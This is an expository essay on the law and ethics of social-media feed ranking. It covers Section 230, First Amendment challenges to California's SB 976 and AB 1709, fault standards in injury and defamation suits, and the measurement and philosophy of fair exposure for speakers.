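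Harm to the user falls between these two. The K.G.M. verdict shows that a jury can find causation, and Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) calls that verdict a landmark. The person the platform allegedly treated carelessly is also the person who got hurt, so no third party's decision comes between the platform's conduct and the injury. Causation is still hard to prove because depression has many causes, and a teenager who already feels miserable may use Instagram more. Lawyers will look for evidence of timing, such as whether her symptoms began before the heavy use and whether they eased when she stopped.

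An injury from copying a video, as in Nylah Anderson's case, is easier to trace to a recommendation than depression is, because it happens at a known time. The platform's records may show that it recommended the video an hour earlier. The platform could blame the user for choosing to copy it, but this defense is much weaker against a ten-year-old than against an adult.

Causation is hardest to prove when the user harms other people, especially when many people act together. The Rohingya women who sued Meta would have had to show that Facebook's ranking contributed to hatred among thousands of users, and that this hatred led to attacks by forces that Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026) describes as military and civilian. The Ninth Circuit ended their case under Section 230, so no jury will consider whether the ranking contributed to the attacks.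 In *M.P.*, the Fourth Circuit did consider causation and found the allegations inadequate.

A victim in such a case can still win if the user's act was the obvious response to what the company did. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers chasing the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. California's highest court upheld a verdict against the station because it was foreseeable that young listeners would drive recklessly to win.

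Suppose the teenager in the example feed copies the rooftop stunt, falls and injures a passer-by. Although the injury is to someone else, the case is much closer to *Weirum* than to Buffalo, because the teenager did not plan to hurt anyone and falling is the most obvious risk of the stunt. The passer-by would still have a harder case than the motorist's family, because the radio station had offered a prize for racing, whereas the platform only predicted that the teenager would watch to the end.

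## Constitutional protection for ranking

If Congress repealed Section 230, platforms could still invoke the First Amendment, which forbids the government to restrict freedom of speech. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a court's award of damages can violate the amendment, so a platform can invoke it against a family's negligence suit as well as a state law.

Section 230 protects a platform because someone else supplied the content, whether or not the platform was expressing anything itself. The First Amendment protects a platform's ranking only if the ranking is expression, and even then the government can sometimes justify a restriction. But Congress can't remove First Amendment protection with an ordinary law.

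### The Texas and Florida laws

In 2021, after the largest platforms had suspended Donald Trump's accounts, Texas and Florida passed must-carry laws, which forbid platforms from removing or demoting certain speech. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from censoring posts because of their viewpoint, and defined censoring to include denying a post "equal access or visibility". Florida barred large platforms from banning candidates for office and from using algorithms to move posts by or about candidates up or down a feed. Both states also required platforms to give users reasons for removing or altering their posts.

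NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld the Texas law. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court set both decisions aside because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan then explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's main feed and YouTube's homepage.

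In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Kagan relied on cases about older ways of presenting other people's speech. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. In *Hurley* (1995), it held that Massachusetts could not force the organizers of a parade to include a group whose message they did not want. Kagan reasoned that a platform makes the same kind of choice when it removes or demotes posts under its own content rules, even if it accepts nearly everything else. Texas could not override that choice just to get a better balance of views. Kosseff, a legal scholar, took the opinion as a sign that the Court will not set different rules for online and offline speech.

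Four other justices joined Kagan's opinion in full. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, argued that the Court had decided only that NetChoice had not yet proved its case, and that the rest of the opinion was not binding. Lower courts have still treated Kagan's explanation as guidance.

### What the Court left open

Kagan's reasoning depends on platforms applying their own content rules. In a footnote, she said the Court was not dealing with "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". EFF reads the opinion as protecting platforms that customize feeds according to their own standards, but leaving open whether feeds customized purely from users' behavior have the same protection.

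Justice Amy Coney Barrett explored the difference in a separate opinion. If people at a platform decided to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and wrote software to find them, she thought the First Amendment would protect that decision even if the software did most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool determine what is hateful. She asked, but did not answer, whether any human being would have made an expressive choice in that case.

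The Court also made it harder to get a quick ruling on whether a law is constitutional. A company can bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that the law is unconstitutional when enforced against that company, or a facial challenge, asking a court to block the law for everyone. To win a facial challenge under the First Amendment, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. If a law covers 100 services and violates the rights of only five, a facial challenge will probably fail, but each of the five can still win an as-applied challenge.

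### California's SB 976

A California law soon raised the question Kagan had reserved. SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, enacted in September 2024, forbids platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. With several exceptions, the term covers any feed of users' posts that a platform selects or orders using information about the user or the user's device, whether or not the feed is shown to be addictive. Minors can still search for posts and see posts from accounts they have asked to follow. Platforms must also let parents limit time on personalized feeds, with a default of one hour a day.

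Until January 1, 2027, the rules apply only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. After that, the platform must determine whether a user is a minor, under regulations from the state's attorney general.

NetChoice sued and lost most of its appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that the group could not bring as-applied claims over the feed rules on its members' behalf, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how that company's algorithm works. He wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and that one that only gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive".

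The facial challenge to the feed rules failed because NetChoice had not shown which services the rules covered. Nelson wondered whether they covered ESPN, Airbnb, chess.com and thousands of others. He conceded that the Supreme Court's test may require evidence that nobody can realistically gather.

NetChoice defeated a California rule that would have hidden the number of likes from minors by default. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually survive strict scrutiny, meaning it must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Nelson held that a like count is speech with a particular content, and that the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The rule making minors' accounts private by default does not depend on what anyone posts, so it faced only intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test, and survived.

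The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, objects that the judges demanded a survey of the internet for the feed rules but not for the rule on likes. It warns that legislators might learn to write vague laws, because judges can more easily picture what a specific law does and strike it down. That is a fair criticism of the ruling on likes, but it doesn't help NetChoice's challenge to the feed rules.

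### Judge Davila's ruling

Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own as-applied challenges. They asked Judge Edward Davila for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the feed rules against them during the lawsuits. To get one, they had to show they were likely to win.

Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, denied the companies' requests on August 5. Each company had argued that its feed conveys a message, roughly that this user will find these posts interesting. Davila answered that the companies do not decide what is interesting, because they leave that to a model that predicts what will keep the user engaged. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

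The companies replied that employees make choices throughout the process, including the choice to maximize engagement. Davila compared their message to a sentence with a blank in it: we are showing you ____ because we think you will like it. He held that editorial judgment lies in filling the blank, which the algorithm does. When a platform bans nudity, people fill the blank.

Most of the ruling depends on this distinction between moderation and personalization. The companies said the two were too intertwined to separate. Davila found that moderation usually comes first and determines which posts can be recommended, and that SB 976 does not regulate it. He also thought moderation expresses a moral judgment that personalization lacks. Showing someone a series of cat videos doesn't express a company's opinion of cats in the way that banning hate speech expresses its opinion that hate speech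 is bad. He noted that a recommendation system may even promote content that the company's own standards condemn, such as posts encouraging self-harm.

The companies also relied on minors' right to receive information. Davila answered that SB 976 removes no posts and that minors can still search for them. EFF argues instead that the law violates teenagers' own right to see recommended posts (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). Search is a poor substitute for recommendations when someone doesn't know a post exists, though teenagers can also find new posts through the accounts they follow.

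### The critics and the appeal

Mike Masnick argued at Techdirt that Davila had relied on awkward language in *Moody*. The majority had left recommendations for a later case, and Barrett had only raised a question, without full briefing and without trying to answer it. Masnick is right that a reserved question is not a ruling against the platforms. But Davila also gave his own reasons, and the appeals court above him had already said what it thought the answer probably was.

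Masnick's headline makes the better point that blocking speech now has constitutional protection but recommending it does not. In a feed with room for 35 posts, including one keeps another out, so it is hard to see why only the exclusion should count as editing. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests, and Personalized Algorithmic Feeds*, Calvert (2026) also criticized the order, arguing that it harms both platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

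The companies appealed. In August, Davila refused to block the law during the appeal, finding that they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). They made the same request to the Ninth Circuit in September (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)). In October, with the appeal still pending, California urged that court to uphold the restrictions, which it called necessary because personalized feeds are "habit-forming" (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)). Davila noted that more evidence could change the outcome.

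California has meanwhile gone further with AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10. It bars platforms from offering features such as endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations to users under 16. Lecher (2026) reports in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* that the law takes effect in January and that the same three companies sued over it in early November. Meta argues in its complaint that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech".

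### New York's law, and courts that disagree

New York had passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in June 2024. It requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving anyone under 18 a feed based on their personal data, or sending them notifications about such a feed between midnight and 6 a.m. The Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Attorney General Letitia James proposed the rules in September 2025. Her office also led a group of states that supported California in court.

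Lindley's ruling in the Buffalo case contradicts Davila's view most directly, because it extended First Amendment protection to algorithmic recommendations. If a judge applied that reasoning to the SAFE for Kids Act, the state would at least have to justify the law. But Lindley ruled on injury claims, not a law about feeds, and New York's highest court later upheld the result on other grounds. The *Bogard* ruling in California also gave platforms First Amendment protection, though for how they handled reports of harmful videos.

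In September 2024, a federal judge in Utah blocked a law that would have disabled autoplay, endless scroll and push notifications for minors. He found that the law singled out speech by its content because it applied only to services for social interaction. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument against California's SB 976.

Even if feeds are expressive, a law like SB 976 might survive. It restricts the use of a minor's data regardless of what the posts are about, and the Ninth Circuit has held that its focus on social media does not make it content-based. The law would then have to pass intermediate scrutiny, and it might fail. Judge Davila earlier applied that test to the Act's limits on notifications and blocked them because they covered social media but not other apps.

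### Is a prediction an expression?

Meta told Davila that its system predicts whether a user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines the predictions into one score. The example feed works the same way, so it is a good test of his comparison with a mirror.

The teenager's behavior supplied nine numbers, three for each post, but the order of the posts also depends on how the platform weights those numbers. Changing one weight is enough to move the friend's photo above the stunt video. The teenager is more likely to like the photo but more likely to finish the video, so the ranking can't simply mirror the teenager's interests, and somebody at the platform chose which of them it would favor.

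But the predictions limit what the weights can do. No combination of positive weights would put the news item first, because its predictions are too low where it would have to beat the other two items. The teenager's behavior therefore kept the news item out of first place, and the platform's formula decided between the other two. Davila is wrong to say that the algorithm merely reflects the user, and the companies would be wrong to say that the order is entirely their own.

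It doesn't follow that the order is expression. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till chooses that spot deliberately, based on how shoppers behave, but few people would call that placement a statement about sweets. The employee who set the weight of 10 may have wanted only to keep people watching. Davila's result is easier to defend on the ground that a decision can be human and deliberate without expressing anything.

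The case for treating ranking as expression is stronger if the platform weighs predictions according to some view of what is worth seeing. YouTube, for example, says it aims for users' long-term satisfaction and not just clicks. Suppose the platform in the example also halves the score of dangerous stunts. The video falls from 4.92 to 2.46, which puts it last, behind the photo at 2.70. That demotion applies a content standard of the kind *Moody* protects, but the final order comes from multiplying it by a prediction about this teenager. Davila's separation works well for a rule that removes posts before ranking begins, but less well here, because a single score combines the judgment and the prediction.

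SB 976 would still let the platform demote stunts for everyone. It would also let the platform show every teenager a list of the week's most-watched videos, which the stunt might top. This suggests that California is regulating a technique rather than a message, which helps the state defend the law, but it also means that the law could still let platforms show teenagers some dangerous videos.

### Whose speech is it?

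Critics complain that platforms call ranking their own speech when a state regulates it but call it other people's speech when a victim sues. Google has made both arguments in one complaint. According to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026), Google argues that Section 230 overrides AB 1709's limits on feeds and autoplay, and that the limits on feeds also violate the First Amendment.

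A platform's claim that the First Amendment protects its choice of posts does not legally conflict with its claim that Section 230 shields it from liability for posts written by others. A critic who dislikes this combination is objecting to Section 230 rather than to the platforms' reasoning.

The companies' descriptions of their own software are harder to reconcile. In *Taamneh*, they benefited from the Court's view of their algorithms as infrastructure that matched any content with any user likely to view it. Before Judge Davila, they stressed their employees' editorial judgments. TikTok said its feed conveys to users that "this content is consistent with our values". Tawainna Anderson's lawyers could fairly ask whether that message accompanied the choking videos. Both accounts may be partly true, because a feed can apply house rules and then match whatever remains to users without regard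 to subject. But a company that emphasizes a different part in each court invites judges to compare its statements.

Its opponents can have the same problem. A plaintiff who relies on *Anderson* needs ranking to be the platform's own speech, while a state defending SB 976 is safest if ranking is nobody's speech. EPIC, at least, avoids this problem. It regretted the reasoning in *Anderson*, and its *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026) supported California on the ground that personalization evaluates "users, not messages".

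Ninth Circuit precedents treat matching users with posts as publishing under Section 230, yet Davila holds, for First Amendment purposes, that the same activity involves no editorial judgment. If both views last, Google's better argument against AB 1709 may be the one under Section 230, because subsection (e)(3) bars liability under inconsistent state laws.

### Proving fault without Section 230

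Repeal would not bring back the strict liability that Prodigy faced. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least when the subject is of public concern. A private person such as Ruiz must prove at least negligence. A public official or celebrity must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true.

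When software sends Dana's post to 5,000 people, usually nobody at the platform has read it. Ruiz would therefore have trouble proving that the platform was careless about the post's truth before he called to complain, but his case would be much stronger after the call. If Dana had accused the mayor instead, a call from the mayor's office denying the story would not be enough by itself.

Dangerous videos raise a harder problem, because they may contain nothing false. In 1979 a stuntman performed a mock hanging on *The Tonight Show*, and a 13-year-old viewer, Nicholas DeFilippo, copied it and died. Rhode Island's highest court ruled for the broadcaster in 1982 because the program had not incited him to do it. Speech is incitement only if it is intended to bring about imminent unlawful action and is likely to succeed. Courts have adapted this test to cases about dangerous imitation, and hardly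 any recommendation algorithm would meet it.

However, NBC showed the stunt to the whole country, while the platform in the example feed picked out one teenager. The standard of fault could therefore depend on whether that choice counts as expression.

| Claim, if Section 230 did not apply | Fault the plaintiff would have to prove |
|---|---|
| False accusation against a public official or celebrity | The platform knew it was false or seriously doubted it |
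| False accusation against Ruiz | At least carelessness about whether it was true |
| Injury from copying the stunt, if ranking is expression | Probably an intention to incite the act |
| Injury from copying the stunt, if ranking is not expression | Perhaps only carelessness in choosing the viewer |
| Illness from lost sleep, if autoplay is not expression | Carelessness in designing the feature |

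The outcome in the fourth row is uncertain even if Davila is right. The teenager was hurt by imitating the performer's video, which is protected expression no matter how the platform chose who would see it. A court might worry that liability for showing the video would lead platforms to remove lawful videos.

Most of these standards depend on what people at the company knew or should have known, which a judge can rarely determine from the complaint alone. If Ruiz sued the small neighborhood forum, the owner might have to hand over emails and testify about the day Ruiz called, even with a good defense under *Gertz*.

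## What fair exposure means and how to measure it

The lawsuits described so far blame platforms for showing people too much of something. Speakers often complain of the opposite, that a platform shows their posts to too few people. Fair exposure is the idea that a platform should distribute attention among speakers or items by a defensible standard. But the people who ask for it have at least five different standards in mind.

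Suppose Ruiz, the baker, posts a truthful reply to Dana's accusation. Her post reached 5,000 of his neighbours, and his reaches 50.

| Standard | What it asks of the platform |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of speakers | Rank both posts by the same rules, whoever wrote them |
| Attention in proportion to merit | Give the reply more attention if it is the better post |
| Political balance | Nothing, unless Dana and Ruiz are on opposing political sides |
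| Audiences' access to varied views | Show the reply to the people who saw the accusation |
| A say for users | Let the neighbours decide whether they want local disputes in their feeds |

The platform may already treat the two speakers equally by applying the same formula to both. But if that formula ranks posts by predicted reactions, and an accusation draws more reactions than a denial, Dana can still get a hundred times the audience.

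### When the standards conflict

Equal treatment can produce political imbalance. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning accounts more than left-leaning ones. But this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Elon Musk. Right-leaning accounts seem to have gained mostly because they posted more agitating material or because Musk replied to or retweeted them.

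If posting style explains the gap, the formula treated both sides alike. Twitter could have closed the gap only by discounting right-leaning posts because of their politics, which is unequal treatment. Musk's role is harder to excuse, because an account that gains from the owner's attention has an advantage that other speakers can't earn by posting better material.

Merit conflicts with balance in a similar way if a platform measures merit by engagement. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from other German parties. AfD members' posts may have drawn more likes and reposts, but the researchers concluded that unknown factors related to party also contributed.

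Giving users a say in their feeds can reduce the variety of views they see. In the data that Efstratiou and colleagues used, people's chronological feeds were more divided along party lines than their algorithmic feeds. But among a politically balanced subset of participants, the chronological feeds contained posts from about 22,900 accounts, compared with 11,800 in the algorithmic feeds. The algorithm concentrated attention on fewer speakers, above all Musk. A more varied feed also may not change users' minds. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a Facebook study in which reducing like-minded posts had no measurable effect on users' attitudes.

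### Exposure in numbers

Computer scientists have mostly worked on the merit standard. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, started from the fact that fewer people look at items further down a list. They gave each position j a weight:

Exposure at rank j = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

First place gets 1, second 0.63, third 0.50 and fourth 0.43. These weights are a convention from research on search engines, and a platform can replace them with measurements of how many people look at each position. Under the merit standard, a ranking is fair to groups X and Y if:

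Average exposure of X / average merit of X = average exposure of Y / average merit of Y

Singh and Joachims used relevance as their measure of merit, meaning the share of users who would find an item relevant.

Suppose four posts compete for four places. Two posts by established authors have relevance scores of 0.82 and 0.80, and two by newcomers have scores of 0.78 and 0.76. If the platform ranks them by relevance, the established authors' average exposure is (1 + 0.63) / 2, or about 0.82, and the newcomers' is (0.50 + 0.43) / 2, or about 0.47. The established authors get 1.75 times as much exposure, although their average relevance is only 1.05 times as high (0.81 against 0.77).

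No single order of these four posts satisfies the formula, but the platform can show different orders to different users. In the table, the more relevant post in each group always comes before the other. The last column is the sum of each post's relevance times its exposure, which measures how much relevant material users get.

| What users see | Exposure of X | Exposure of Y | Ratio | Relevance delivered |
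|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees X, X, Y, Y | 0.82 | 0.47 | 1.75 | 2.042 |
| 50% see X, X, Y, Y and 50% see Y, Y, X, X | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.028 |
| 54.6% see X, X, Y, Y and 45.4% see Y, Y, X, X | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 2.029 |
| 57.4% see X, Y, X, Y and 42.6% see Y, X, Y, X | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 2.032 |

Splitting users equally between the two orders gives both groups the same exposure and reduces the relevance delivered by 0.7%. The merit standard allows the established authors slightly more exposure. Meeting it reduces relevance by 0.6% with the same two orders, or by 0.5% with the interleaved orders in the last row. Singh and Joachims's method searches for the mix that reduces relevance least.

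Fairness only slightly reduces the relevance of what users see here because the posts are almost equally good. If the newcomers' posts had relevance of only 0.04 and 0.02, equal exposure would reduce it by about 20%. Exposure in proportion to merit would be impossible, because the established authors would deserve 27 times the newcomers' average exposure, and a ranking with four places can give them at most 1.75 times as much.

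A ranking can also be fair to groups and unfair to individuals. In the interleaved mix, the post with relevance 0.82 gets 1.79 times the exposure of the other established author's post, which has relevance 0.80, up from 1.58 times in the original order. The platform could treat each post as its own group and rotate all four through every position, which would lower the ranking's relevance by 0.8%.

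All these figures assume that a post's position determines how much attention it gets. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) points out that a post with a striking picture can draw more attention than its position predicts. Researchers have also proposed many competing measures of fairness. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined those that compare individual items' exposure without considering relevance, and found limitations in every one. Some of these limitations can make a score hard or impossible to interpret.

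### Measuring live feeds

Outsiders can't easily tell whether one post got more exposure than another because it was better. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, avoided much of this problem by comparing posts with identical text. They studied Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a feed algorithm for others to use. Between February and April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes. They found 64,853 cases in which different authors posted the same text within two hours of each other and competed for places in the same feed.

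In 33% of these cases, one copy made the list and another did not. The author's history on that feed best predicted which copy would rank higher. When the feed had shown one author's posts before but not the other's, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the newcomer had more followers, their copy ranked lower 74% of the time. None of the 304 post features the researchers tested, such as whether a post included an image, explained the gap.

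These results are good evidence of unequal exposure but weaker evidence of unfairness. Most of the feeds' algorithms are secret, and some feeds may include only accounts their creators chose, which would produce the same pattern. Many of the duplicates were headlines, and readers may reasonably prefer headlines from a familiar source.

To measure political balance, researchers usually compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model controlled each account and reacted to posts as a person with a given background and politics might. For each kind of content, the researchers calculated:

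Amplification = (share of the algorithmic feed / share of the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts from 14.9% in the chronological feed to about 18.4%, an amplification of 23.3%. It amplified toxic posts by 39.2%. Left-leaning posts fell by 6.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts about as much for left-leaning accounts (22.3%) as for right-leaning accounts (24.5%), so it was not simply giving each side what it agreed with. These results are compatible with Efstratiou and colleagues' findings, because the amplification figure doesn't separate a post's politics from its style.

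The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the accounts had chosen whom to follow from X's suggestions. X had therefore already influenced the feed that was supposed to show what users would see without its algorithm. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will Amplification Mean in Court*, doubt that lawmakers should use the word "amplification", because its meaning is often unclear. A post might count as amplified compared with a chronological feed, with the average post, or with a world in which the platform doesn't exist.

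Reading X's published code is not enough to determine whether its feed gives posts fair exposure. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 code release backward from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. An auditor may therefore learn that X lowers the score of a certain kind of post but not by how much.

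### Where merit comes from

The hardest part of the merit standard is measuring merit. Platforms usually estimate it from past engagement, which depends on how much exposure a post has already had.

Suppose two posts are equally good, and 80% of the people who notice either one will like it. A platform shows both to 1,000 users, always in the same order. All 1,000 notice the first post and 631 notice the second, so they get about 800 and 505 likes. If the platform treats likes as merit, the first post has 1.58 times the merit of the second. It also had 1.58 times the exposure, so the ranking passes the merit test perfectly, even though the order caused the whole difference in likes.

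The platform can correct for this by dividing each post's likes by the number of people who noticed it, which gives 80% for both. Singh and Joachims cite more sophisticated versions of this correction. But the correction can't help a post that nobody has seen, because the post has no views or likes to calculate a rate from. A platform has to give newcomers some exposure before it can know what they deserve, and X does a little of this when it lifts one little-seen post by a small account.

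Even perfectly corrected engagement data would measure only how people react. Singh and Joachims note that female job applicants might score three percentage points lower than men on relevance because 3% of employers are biased against them. A ranking that gave applicants exposure in proportion to relevance would then pass that bias on. Reactions can also differ from what users say they want, as Milli and colleagues found in their audit. Somebody therefore has to decide which reactions count as evidence of merit, because engagement data alone can't settle it.

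### Lazar's argument

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that whoever makes such decisions governs other people and owes them a justification. The argument, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2023), runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost anyone can now publish, so the scarce resource is attention.
2. A platform cannot avoid distributing attention, because any design helps some speakers reach an audience and hinders others.
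3. By doing so, platforms set and enforce the terms on which people communicate, which is a form of governing.
4. Those who govern must be able to justify what they use their power for, who gave them the right to it, and how they exercise it.

Lazar then proposes a standard for speakers, based on John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. Like a desirable job, an audience is something not everyone can have. Talent and effort may affect who gets one, but morally irrelevant factors should not. The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung had defended a fair opportunity for expression that "is not a right to have others listen". Lazar goes further, arguing that people have some right to be listened to by an appropriate audience, though they can forfeit it by what they say.

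Lazar would consider a less equal distribution of exposure among speakers if it served audiences much better. He rejects the chronological feed as a neutral solution. He sees avoiding judgments about posts as an advantage, but objects that the feed leaves users to do all the filtering and gives up the chance to help people find others who share their concerns.

The first part of Lazar's argument is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on anyone having a right to an audience. A platform that can cut a speaker's reach from 5,000 to 50 should be able to say what rule it applied and let outsiders check that it applies the rule consistently. His standard for speakers is more open to dispute because people disagree about which factors are irrelevant. A Bluesky feed that favors familiar authors might be excluding newcomers arbitrarily, or it might be using the familiar authors' track records as evidence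 of quality.

### Whether anyone has a claim to an audience

Arc Digital's *Are Algorithms Incompatible With Free Speech?* argues that a platform does not wrong speakers by not promoting them. It says that withholding a boost interferes with someone's speech only "if you were owed algorithmic boosting", and that helping others is not necessarily unjust. Grimmelmann's *Listeners' Choices* (2019) describes speech as a matching problem in which speakers and listeners choose each other. He finds that US free-speech law consistently honors listeners' choices.

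A platform also could not guarantee every user a right to a large audience, because the total number of views is limited. If the average user writes one post a day and sees 200, the average post gets 200 views, however the platform ranks them. Every post that gets a million views leaves fewer for the rest.

Speakers may still have a claim to compete on fair terms, even though these points rule out a claim to any particular number of viewers. Fair competition is closer to what Lazar wants and to the equal opportunity to reach others, which the philosopher Étienne Brown (2024) defended as a moral right in a talk. Similarly, an employer owes no applicant a job but can still wrong one by throwing away applications from people of a certain race. Listeners' choices don't fully answer this claim either, because Ruiz's neighbours can't choose to read a reply they never learn about.

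A different objection is that any imposed standard gives power to whoever sets it. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) describes a method for steering exposure toward a target, but leaves the choice of target to the application and the platform's objectives. A government could choose a target that favors its supporters. Lazar shares this worry and calls states the biggest threats to communicative justice. He wants elected governments to set a broad mandate but stay out of day-to-day decisions about the feed.

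This is a strong reason not to let officials decide how much attention each speaker deserves. But ranking by engagement is also a standard, and the platform's owner sets it, so the same reason doesn't justify leaving things as they are.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Attention Is Power* (2025) would let individuals and communities decide for themselves what to listen to. Lazar doubts this is enough, because choices that suit each person can add up to a public debate that serves people badly. Bluesky offers a partial test. Its roughly 40,000 custom feeds give users far more choice than X users have, yet identical posts still get very different exposure within a single feed. Choice protects users from a ranking they dislike, but it does much less for speakers. If Ruiz's neighbours all picked feeds without local disputes, none of them would see his reply.

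## Whether speakers can demand fair exposure in law

Suppose Ruiz, whose truthful reply reached 50 neighbours while Dana's accusation reached 5,000, sues the platform for fairer exposure. In the United States he would almost certainly lose. No general law gives a speaker a right to an audience, and a platform can usually defend itself with both paragraphs of Section 230(c) and the First Amendment. Speakers have done better when the platform made them a specific promise. Courts have also allowed claims over unequal exposure to advertisements for housing, insurance and education, but the plaintiffs were people who wanted to see the ads, not the advertisers.

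### The lawsuits against YouTube

Conservative, gay and Black video makers have sued YouTube, saying it held back their videos because of who they were or what they believed. Prager University, a nonprofit that makes conservative videos and is not a university, objected when YouTube tagged several dozen of them as unsuitable for Restricted Mode, a setting users can turn on to avoid material about sex, drugs, war and other mature subjects.

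In 2020, the Ninth Circuit rejected Prager University's argument that YouTube had become a public forum and had violated Prager's First Amendment rights. According to Justia's *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020), the court relied on a Supreme Court ruling that merely hosting other people's speech does not turn a private company into an arm of the government. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so YouTube's size made no difference. Prager also called YouTube's statements about its commitment to free speech false advertising, but the court treated them as boasts that nobody could prove true or false.

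Prager sued again, this time in California's courts under state law. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that Section 230 protected YouTube's decisions to restrict the videos and to keep advertising off them, as the law firm Severson & Werson's *Prager Univ. v. Google, LLC* (2022) reported.

A video counts as third-party content even when its maker is the one suing, because (c)(1) requires only that the information come from someone other than the platform. In *Divino Group v. Google*, brought in 2019 by gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender creators, Judge Virginia DeMarchi also found that removing, restricting or demonetizing a video (cutting it off from advertising income) is a traditional function of a publisher. Goldman (2022), in *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube’s Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation*, added that courts should give little weight to hand-picked examples of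 inconsistency, because plaintiffs can always find some.

On DeMarchi's reading, paragraph (c)(1) would have protected YouTube from these claims even if the creators had shown that YouTube restricted a video of a gay wedding but not an almost identical video of a straight wedding. This is because the paragraph has no good-faith condition.

Paragraph (c)(2)(A) does require good faith, and speakers would prefer to argue about that. In his 2020 statement, Justice Thomas complained that courts had let platforms avoid the requirement by applying (c)(1) to removals too. Good faith was at issue when the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent its messages to users' spam folders for a short period each month from February to September 2022. Judge Daniel Calabretta called it a "close case" but dismissed it because the RNC had not alleged enough to show bad faith,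 according to TechRadar's *Gmail does not discriminate against Republicans, judge rules*. A speaker who sees only that traffic has fallen will often have the same trouble, since the evidence of motive is inside the company.

Even if Section 230 did not apply, a platform could argue that an order to restore or promote a video would override its choice of what to present. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in *Moody* for feeds that apply a platform's content rules. *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* (Goldman, 2023) also cites *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The comparison is imperfect because the designer would have written each site herself.

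### When the platform made a promise

By 2023 the *Divino* creators had one claim left. They argued that YouTube had breached the implied covenant of good faith, a duty not to deprive the other side of what a contract promises. They conceded that no contract term required YouTube to post their videos and that YouTube had broad discretion to restrict or demonetize them. Judge DeMarchi dismissed the claim.

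The plaintiffs had found one sentence in YouTube's community guidelines that might have helped them. It said that YouTube applied its rules equally to all creators, whatever their subject, background or politics. But YouTube apparently added that sentence in 2021, two years after they sued. Goldman was astonished that YouTube's lawyers had allowed it during a lawsuit on this very point.

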